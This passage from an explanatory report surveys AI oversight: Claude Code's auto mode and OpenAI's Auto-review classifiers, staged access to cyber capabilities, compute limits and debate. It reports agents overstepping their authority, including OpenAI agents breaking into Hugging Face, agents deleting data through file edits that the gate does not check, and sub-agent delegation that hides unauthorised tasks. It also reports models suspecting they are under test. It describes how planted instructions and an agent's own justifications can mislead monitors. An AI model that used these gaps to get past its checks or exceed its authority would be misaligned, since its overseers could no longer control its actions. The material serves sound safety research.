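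The version that Kramár and colleagues chose averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless requests. When another model had rewritten the attacks to disguise them, it missed 42%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model they used as a judge, missed 21%.

When the probe passed about 8% of requests to Flash, the two together made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error overlap. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beats Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the formula, passing on 8% of average requests would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every request. The lower figure must therefore come from a setting that passes on fewer requests, or from the passed-on requests being shorter than average.

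### Claude Code's auto mode

A request for help with a weapon can be judged mostly by its content, but auto mode, the automatic gate in Claude Code, also has to judge what the user wanted, for example when an agent is about to delete a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the mode as a research preview in March. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

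In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. Some branches exist only on the user's computer, and others are on a server shared with colleagues.

1. The agent searches the project's files. Tools that can only read or search are on a fixed allowlist, so this needs no further check.
2. It corrects a file inside the project folder. Auto mode allows such edits without a check, because version-control software lets the user review and undo them.
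3. It prepares a command that would delete branches on the shared server. Commands, web requests, outside tools and changes beyond the project folder all go to a classifier. The first stage answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. The first stage flags the command, so the second stage reads the same text again and reasons before it decides. It blocks the command because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.
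5. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, such as deleting only local branches. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the gate returns the decision to the user. If no user is present, the program stops.

The second stage runs only on flagged actions, which saves computation. Its input differs from the first stage's only in the final instruction, so it can also reuse nearly all of the first stage's processing.

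Users can keep their own narrow rules, such as one allowing a program that tidies up code. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. The default policy lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, including sending internal data outside the company and switching off logs. In August 2026, Anthropic described a further category that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. To send secrets to an outside server, for example, users must run the command themselves or leave auto mode.

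### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's reasons

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's other text because it could mislead the classifier. For example, an agent trying to finish its task may write that a deletion is safe because the user "implicitly approved" it, and the classifier may accept this. The software also removes tool results because they include web pages and files in which outsiders can plant instructions.

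Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on real cases where the agent had gone too far. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Removing this text also removes useful evidence. In the invoice example, such a classifier would receive "pay this supplier's invoice" and a payment call with an account number. Its input would not show that the number came from the invoice, which was the most revealing fact in the case. Anthropic accepts this loss to protect the classifier from planted text.

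It has since restored some of the missing context from safer sources. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the classifier now receives data from the version-control software showing what would be lost. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier receives data showing whether the destination is public or private. These facts come from the computer system, so the agent's own account of events can't distort them.

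A separate probe scans web pages and files before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions. An attacker would have to evade the probe, mislead the agent, and make it propose an action that looks acceptable to a classifier that never receives the planted text.

### Checks when one agent hands work to another

A hand-over between agents can make an unauthorised task look authorised. Suppose a user asks the main agent to find out why a test fails, and the main agent tells a sub-agent to delete the test database. A classifier monitoring the sub-agent treats the main agent's instruction as the user's message, so the deletion appears to be what the user wanted. The CaMeL agents of Peters-Gill and colleagues had the same weakness.

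Auto mode therefore runs its classifier when the main agent delegates the task, while the user's real request is still available for comparison, and the classifier can block the delegation. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a sub-agent's own permission setting has no effect when its parent runs in auto mode, so a sub-agent can't avoid the classifier with a laxer setting.

The classifier runs again when the sub-agent finishes, because the sub-agent may have read text that misled it. This second check covers everything the sub-agent did. If it finds a problem, the main agent still receives the results, but with a warning attached. This preserves useful work, but the protection depends on how the main agent responds to the warning.

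### The two stages' errors

Anthropic measured auto mode on three sets of actions: real tool calls by its employees, real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and artificial attempts to send data out of the company.

| | False blocks on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
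| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms, reducing false blocks from 850 to 40. It also releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage correctly flagged. As in the accounts example, each further stage removes false alarms but adds misses.

Whether the second stage is worth adding depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. If 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous, it prevents about 800 false blocks but lets through one more dangerous action. If 100 are dangerous, it lets through about ten more. The estimate of extra misses is rough because it rests on only 52 cases. The first stage alone missed three or four of them and the whole cascade missed about nine, a difference of five or six.

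In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good. It is hard to turn a sentence into exact limits, which also makes the first step of a delegation chain difficult.

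### Later results and why they don't form a trend

In the August 2026 study, auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands and missed 116. The paid testers caught six of the missed commands, so also requiring their approval would have raised the share stopped by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to a set of attacks that Apollo kept secret from Anthropic throughout. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

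The miss rates of 17%, 11% and 7% come from different kinds of cases, so they don't show steady progress. The 52 overeager actions were hard to judge because they were close to what the user had requested. The commands in the August study were clearly dangerous. Apollo designed its attacks to get past the classifier, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a rate for real traffic.

Anthropic also did not publish new false-block rates with the later results, and a classifier can reduce its misses simply by blocking more. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the gate is useful. But false blocks alone could produce that figure. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 calls would include a block even if every call were harmless.

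### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 tasks that involved running and maintaining software systems. The user's aim was clear in each task, but the instructions left open which items the agent should change, how many, or how risky the change was. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority.

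Part of this came from the second step of the design, which never sends edits inside the project folder to the classifier. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often got the same result by editing a file. Of the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it still missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

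Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts the 17%, because they made their tasks ambiguous on purpose and ordinary work is usually clearer. They also ran their test in April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Still, the test focuses on the weakness that Anthropic itself had found, and the result suggests that users can reduce their risk by naming exactly what the agent may change.

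A second outside test, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is less direct because it used Anthropic's design and rules without its models. The agent came from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and the classifier was an OpenAI model. On 682 tasks in which careless work would cause harm, auto mode reduced the share that ended in harm from 19.7% with no approval to 14.8%. It also reduced the share that the agent completed safely from 57.4% to 44.0%. These tasks are much more dangerous than ordinary work, but the result shows that a gate can block a lot of useful work while preventing only a quarter of the harm.

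Neither test repeats Anthropic's own measurements, which use private records of its employees' sessions. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the 0.4% or the 17%.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

The first check on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a sandbox in which it may read files, edit within a chosen folder and run commands without review. A second agent examines only the actions that would reach outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

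In the formula, f is 7.2%, and the first stage needs no language model. But the sandbox doesn't check what the agent does within its own folder, so the agent can delete the wrong file there, just as auto mode allows edits within the project.

The reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it sees the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. It could therefore notice that an account number came from an invoice, but the agent's explanations and planted text could also influence it. The two companies made opposite choices about what to show the checker, and no published test isolates the effect of that choice.

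The reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial overeager actions and 0.7% of attacks with planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues note that the rate for attacks rises to 9.8% if it includes attempts to delete or alter data, many of which they consider too minor to block. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. It wrongly blocked at most 0.9%, since some refusals may have been correct. Testers also managed to mislead the reviewer in some cases, and OpenAI doesn't present it as a guarantee.

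Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review. The company ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference comes from the models. With all checks off, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. The test used a version of Auto-review that OpenAI has since replaced.

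### Judging a command by its effects

All these gates evaluate an action before it happens, mostly from text, so like human reviewers they have trouble with commands whose text doesn't show their effects. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project can change it to delete the program itself.

Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each task with a version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 64 of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 73 without any approval, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

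Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the agent's working environment with no network connection. Software records which files the command changed, which passwords it read and which connections it attempted. The software condenses this record into a report of about a kilobyte, and a language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the software keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

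With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the gate blocked 1% of the harmless twins. Without the report, the same model blocked 62% of the twins because it could not rule out danger. Asking it to predict the command's effects reduced harm to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 62% of the twins. Observing the effects therefore prevented most of the needless blocks, and raised the cost only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task. The typical approval took 3.2 seconds, so 200 approvals in sequence would add almost 11 minutes.

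The report helped a weaker model less. The share of harmless twins it blocked fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Even with the evidence in its input, the model classified some of the damage as acceptable.

Caper works only where software can undo what the command did. It can test a deletion on a copy of the files, but a payment is harder to reverse than a change to a folder. For the €18,400 invoice, a test without a network connection would show that the agent tried to contact the bank, but not who owns the account.

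## Staged access to dangerous capabilities and to computing power

Whether a command is acceptable can depend on who gives it, so a report of its effects is not always enough to judge it. A program that breaks into a web server does the same thing whether the server's owner or a thief runs it. AI developers therefore also restrict who may use a capability at all. Governments could similarly restrict access to the computing power that developers need to create such capabilities.

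### A service instead of a copy

A language model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it, alter it and run it unsupervised. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an alternative in which the model stays on the developer's computers and users send it requests. The developer can then restrict what people do with the model and stop them from removing the restrictions. Shevlane considers cloud services the best way to do this, because a developer has less control over software that runs on a user's own machine.

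A service can also treat users differently, which helps when the wording of a request doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or from someone who wants to attack it.

As with suspicious orders, the service should block a request if p > B/(B + H), where p is the probability that the user is malicious, B is the loss from blocking a legitimate user, and H is the harm from helping a malicious one. If H is 10,000 times B, the service should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being malicious. If one in 1,000 such requests from the public is malicious, but only one in 100,000 from vetted users, the service should refuse the public and help the vetted users, even when their requests are identical.

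### One model for several kinds of user

OpenAI rates its models against risk thresholds in a policy it calls the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough:

- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
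- The model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. OpenAI released the model in September 2026 but limited its use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

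That month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards and is open only to vetted users.

Anthropic uses a less capable model to answer some blocked requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it.

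A developer that wants to open a capability to vetted users may have to retrain the model as well as switch off its classifiers, because the model itself has learned to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test with advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on and 2.0% with the outer safeguards removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI therefore had to train and maintain a separate model to provide the capability.

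The public version also has to withstand people who try to get the restricted capability from it. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and later investigations have to deal with the remaining 8.5%.

### How the tiers changed in late 2026

By the end of November, both companies had several tiers for security work.

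| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, for work such as code review and malware analysis |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to specialised ones |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, maintainers of open-source software, and researchers with a record of finding flaws | Incident response, malware analysis and the study of flaws |
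| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test their defences |

Anthropic also has a third tier, Specialized Access. Higher tiers have fewer blocks and stricter identity and security requirements, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the programme.

OpenAI had planned to extend Astra's advanced cybersecurity features to Daybreak Blue after the first tests. But according to OpenAI's help page, Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra only if they work in an organisation with Red approval. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, they need Red itself. Independent researchers therefore normally can't get the less restricted version of either model.

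GPT-6.2 Astra is also more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra. In a test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the older model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI tightened the default limits and acknowledged that the new model was less useful even for permitted security work.

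Anthropic instead widened access. On 6 October, it opened Mythos 5.1 to applicants in all three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Until then, only selected American organisations could use it. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust, but the drop in blocks alone doesn't show whether they are more accurate or just more lenient.

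### Vetting, logging and withdrawal

OpenAI asks applicants who they are, what security work they do and how they intend to use the model. It also considers whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Paying for the service doesn't guarantee approval. The extra capabilities are off by default, and after approval an administrator chooses which employees or projects may use them. An organisation needs separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI introduced in November, and must connect from network addresses on an approved list.

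Much of staged access is protection against stolen accounts. OpenAI says thousands of professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. If there were 5,000 accounts, each with a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a given year, thieves would take over about five a year. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a physical security key. Anthropic gave Defense Access users until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, which work like passwords for programs.

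Vetting establishes who the users are, but not whether they are authorised to attack a particular server. OpenAI has users promise to stay within the law and their authorisation, and monitors what they do. Anthropic blocks some actions even for approved testers. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética* lists ransomware and damage to physical systems among the actions blocked with Red Team Access.

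Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data. At OpenAI, approval doesn't entitle a customer to "zero data retention", which customers must seek separately. Logs help AI companies investigate misuse, but they may also describe flaws that a customer hasn't fixed yet, which anyone who stole the logs could exploit.

The company can withdraw access by changing a setting on its own servers, without having to recover copies of the model. It can also restrict an account without closing it. Astra, for instance, refuses more kinds of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI makes these decisions itself. Its help page directs users to customer support if a block seems mistaken, but mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company.

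### Gates during development

A model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing incidents showed in the summer of 2026. Developers therefore also need gates on training and internal use.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company paused some training for two weeks to isolate its systems better and extend monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements. In November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had briefly paused training its most capable systems and had only recently resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't stay within its authorisation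 as well as the company wanted.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a further gate, an evaluation of the model's behaviour required before internal use. GPT-6.2 Astra then became OpenAI's first public model to reach the "High" threshold for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. Before employees used it more widely, OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

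These gates delayed valuable work, so they were more than a formality. But OpenAI wrote the requirements and decided when it had met them. The tests behind such decisions may also be getting less reliable. Suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

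The checks also use a lot of computing power. OpenAI monitors every use of tools by Astra in its public service and says this has a "significant compute cost", but gives no percentage.

#### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*, Aguirre proposes requirements that depend on whether an AI system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. If it is strong in two of them, the developer must register the training with a national authority and get a safety case approved before deployment. If it is strong in all three, the authority must also approve a safety and security plan before training starts.

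An authority could go further and make each stage of training depend on an updated safety case. If it required a review at 10^25 operations and again each time the total doubled, a developer would need seven reviews before reaching 10^27. If training stopped for two weeks at each one, the reviews would add 14 weeks to a run of about 17 weeks. The developer could avoid most of this delay by continuing to train during each review, but the model might then gain a dangerous ability before the review ended.

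A safety case for training is also harder to write than one for deployment, because the developer has to predict what the model will be able to do after the next stage and can't rely on tests of a finished model. OpenAI's restart in August followed the same principle, since the run had to wait for better protection, but the restart didn't need approval from an outside authority.

#### Evaluators inside the company

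In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

Since then, three outside organizations, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, have tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Testing a model before release is a more limited role than the one Amodei described, and it doesn't show that either company has carried out its commitment. An evaluator inside the company could follow a training run and ask about failed tests that never reach a published report. The evaluator would also need the power to stop the run in order to act as a gate.

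### Limits on training and running a model

Thresholds based on ability require someone to measure that ability correctly. Computing power is easier to measure, so Aguirre wants governments to prohibit any model that uses more than 10^27 operations for training or more than 10^20 operations per second when running. His plan also has two lower thresholds. The examples below assume chips that perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and ignore time lost to inefficiency.

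| Threshold | What it would trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations for training | Registration with a US agency | 28 hours on 100,000 chips |
| 10^18 operations per second in one cluster | Regular permission from a remote "governor" | 1,000 chips |
| 10^27 operations for training | Prohibition | 116 days on 100,000 chips |
| 10^20 operations per second when running | Prohibition | 100,000 chips |

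The training limit caps the computation used to create a model. Aguirre counts every computation that could have affected the result, so a developer can't avoid the limit by dividing the work. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, which then produces examples for training a smaller one. If training the smaller model takes another 3 × 10^26 operations, its total is 1.1 × 10^27, which exceeds the limit.

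Aguirre doesn't count the operations used to train models that people then discard on the basis of human judgment. A company could therefore train ten models with 9 × 10^26 operations each and keep the best. It would have used 9 × 10^27 operations in total, but the model it kept would be within the limit.

The limit on running a model caps the computing power it can use at any moment. A model with a trillion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so 10^20 operations per second would produce 50 million tokens per second, enough for a million agents writing 50 tokens per second each. The limit would matter most for an enormous group of agents that share their results.

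It is less clear how the limit would apply to an ordinary chat service. Unrelated conversations don't affect each other, so under Aguirre's exact definition they should count separately. But he also suggests using the speed of the whole cluster as an approximation, which would count them together. A regulator would have to decide whether a popular service and a million cooperating agents should face the same rule.

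Better algorithms would gradually weaken both limits. If the computing needed for a given model halved every year, one that takes 10^27 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^26 in three years. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limits for this reason, or raise them if developers could show that larger systems were safe.

Only the weaker parts of this plan have precedents in law. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but the government has since rescinded it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Neither rule prohibited training above its threshold.

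### Chips that need permission

Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through the hardware. One way to build his remote governor would be a licence that the chips themselves check:

1. The operator of a cluster asks the governor for a certain number of operations and sends data on what the chips have done so far.
2. If the governor approves, it sends a licence with a digital signature. The licence names the chips, the number of operations and an expiry date.
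3. The chips verify the signature and count their operations.
4. When they have used up the allowance, they stop until they receive another licence.

The chips could also require signatures from several parties, such as two governments and an international agency. If each party is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, requests that need all three signatures will fail about 3% of the time. Requiring any two signatures lowers the failure rate to about 0.03%, but it lets two parties approve a run over the third one's objection.

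Phones and games consoles already block software that lacks a valid signature, so the basic technique is familiar. Nobody has yet shown that it works against a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. Aguirre expects that updates to existing hardware could meet many of his requirements, but that lasting protection would need new generations of chips. Keep The Future Human calls for a major government programme to develop these mechanisms, which suggests that much work remains.

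Aguirre's plan doesn't include an estimate of the hardware's cost. Checking a signature takes a tiny fraction of a chip's time, so most of the performance loss would come from waiting for new licences. A licence for 10^22 operations would last a 1,000-chip cluster less than three hours, and one for 10^24 operations about 12 days. Short licences let the governor stop a run sooner, but they also mean that even a brief failure of the governor's computers would leave chips idle. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, an hour's stop would cost the operator of 100,000 chips $200,000.

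The governor would also be a tempting target. Someone who stole its signing keys could approve a forbidden run, and someone who disabled it could shut down everyone's AI systems, including those of hospitals and banks. Requiring several signatures makes it harder to approve a forbidden run with stolen keys but can make the governor easier to disable.

A count of operations isn't enough to enforce the training limit, because it can't show whether two clusters contributed to the same model, or whether one model's answers helped to train another. To find out, the governor would need data about a company's projects. This creates a privacy problem, because competitors and foreign governments would want to see that data. Reporting only totals protects a company's secrets better but makes it easier to hide a forbidden run.

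### When defenders have to wait

The most immediate objection to staged access is that it slows down people who repair software. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have faced high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at first than it wanted.

unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants in Anthropic's restricted pilot programme found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. One analyst at Booz Allen, a consulting firm, reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, work the firm says would once have taken a larger team several months. The participants reported these results themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many the participants repaired.

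People still have to check the flaws and approve the repairs, and Anthropic expects this to become the bottleneck. If each repair took four hours of human work, 129,000 of them would take about 250 working years. Wider access to the model would help people find more flaws, but anyone without enough staff to repair them would gain little.

This reply doesn't help a small organisation that can't get approval. Anthropic has tried to reach such users by accepting regional hospitals and municipal utilities, and aims to answer applications for Defense Access within days. It also lets business customers outside its verification programme use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code and tracks repairs. This is a narrower form of structured access, since customers get the service without free use of the model.

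For defenders, cost can be as much of an obstacle as getting approval for access. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI spent $1.2 million on a search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The search led to patches for 948 potential problems, at about $1,270 each. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits, which may help more of them than faster approval would.

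### Who controls access

Staged access also gives a few companies power over everyone else's security, because they can decide which banks, governments and researchers receive the best tools first. OpenAI hasn't published the names of its first testers. A company may have a commercial reason to approve an applicant, since Fortune reports that OpenAI considers defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. This conflict of interest makes an independent gatekeeper desirable.

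Aguirre recognises the danger but doubts that releasing the weights to everyone would solve it. He points out that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the operating system market even though free alternatives exist. He prefers AI systems that governments or nonprofits develop for the public, with access that depends on risk. This would spread control among more institutions, but a government agency could favour its allies, so applicants would need a way to challenge its decisions.

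Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, limit what any of these institutions can achieve. Their developers can't log how people use a copy or take it back, and Aguirre warns that users can usually remove the built-in safety measures. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use such models. Their complaint supports giving trustworthy defenders access quickly, but it less clearly supports giving everyone access, because releasing a stronger restricted model could help attackers do things that open models can't.

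How long restricted access gives defenders an advantage depends on how fast open models catch up. In February 2026, OpenAI expected many models with strong cybersecurity skills, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon. If an open model matches a restricted one after six months, defenders have six months to find and repair the flaws it could exploit. A defender who waits one month for approval to use the restricted model loses a sixth of that time.

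Limits on computing power could delay the training of stronger open models but would have little effect on copies already in circulation. A model that runs on eight chips uses less than a hundredth of the computing power that would trigger Aguirre's remote governor.

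## Overseeing work that people cannot check directly

Staged access determines who may use a capable model, but approved users still have to decide whether the model's work is right. The testers who let dangerous commands through could have recognised them by checking more carefully, but careful checking isn't enough for a 3,000-page tax reform or a program with a million lines of code. If reviewers can't tell good work from bad, their approval does little more than record who gave it.

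Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one of the best known. In a zero-sum game, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder in this game than refuting a lie.

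Debate is mainly a way to train models. A system that has learned to win debates can later answer questions without an opponent, so people do most of their judging during training. A developer could also use debate to check answers, with a second model looking for flaws in each one before anyone relies on it.

### One error in a long calculation

Suppose the accounts agent adds up a year's 1,024 payments and reports a total that is €9,000 too high, because it entered payment 701 as €10,400 instead of €1,400. At ten seconds per entry, a clerk would need almost three hours to check the sum. In a debate, a second model challenges the agent:

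1. The agent states its running total after 512 payments. The challenger has added up the payments too and agrees with this figure, so the error must be in the second half.
2. The agent states its total after 768 payments. This is already €9,000 too high, so the challenger points to payments 513 to 768.
3. They keep halving the range. After ten choices, only payment 701 is left.
4. The agent has claimed a total of €1,612,300 after 700 payments and €1,622,700 after 701. The clerk opens the invoice, sees €1,400 and rules for the challenger.

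The clerk has read one invoice and done one subtraction. A sum of a million payments would take 20 choices but still only one check. If the agent's total were correct, a dishonest challenger would also end up at a single entry, where the clerk would find nothing wrong.

The procedure saves human time, but its compute overhead is roughly 100% because the challenger also has to add up all the payments.

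Irving and colleagues describe this halving for counting prime numbers and running a simulation. The halving works only if each step follows from the previous one by a fixed rule. In a simulation with random events, a dishonest model could choose events that each look plausible but together are extremely unlikely.

### What debate can decide in theory

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the computation needed to solve them grows with the length of the question, n. Growth is polynomial if it stays below a fixed power of n, such as n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon exceeds what any computer can do.

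Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H. On its own, H can solve the problems in a class called P. If a model shows H a proposed solution x to check, H can decide the problems in a larger class, NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, a claim about the question q is true when

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that some statement x convinces H whatever the opponent replies. More turns add more of these alternating conditions, which leads to the paper's theorem: for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

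PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. One example is playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. The judge rules only once, at the end of the debate.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power and that the judge applies H without mistakes. In the paper's far more modest experiment, two systems revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that could see only six of them. The debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

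### Debate with limited computing

Real models have limited computing power, so a dishonest debater might win because its opponent lacks the computing power to refute it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with no limit.

In the simplest version, one model writes out its whole argument and the other disputes one step. A person judges only that step. In cross-examination, the judge questions separate copies of the model that can't communicate with each other, and their answers must be consistent.

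Let T be the number of steps in the full argument and l the length of a question to a human judge. Up to constant factors, the theorems give these bounds:

| Human judges | Honest debater's computing | Computing to run the check | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the same answer to the same question | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Vary in their answers | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

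Without cross-examination, the theorem for consistent judges still needs only a constant number of human judgments, but the check requires S log T computation, where S is the memory the calculation uses. That number also stays the same if the model has to propose the solution itself, provided people could verify its argument in T steps.

K measures how sensitive the final answer is to the judges' opinions. If the judges' probability of saying yes shifts by at most one percentage point on each question, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K points. In the paper's example, a model reviewing studies of caffeine and learning excludes one as flawed and estimates that 75% of people would agree. If the opponent objects, human raters examine that study, and the model wins if about 75% of them agree.

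In this second version, the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise the accuracy to about 98%.

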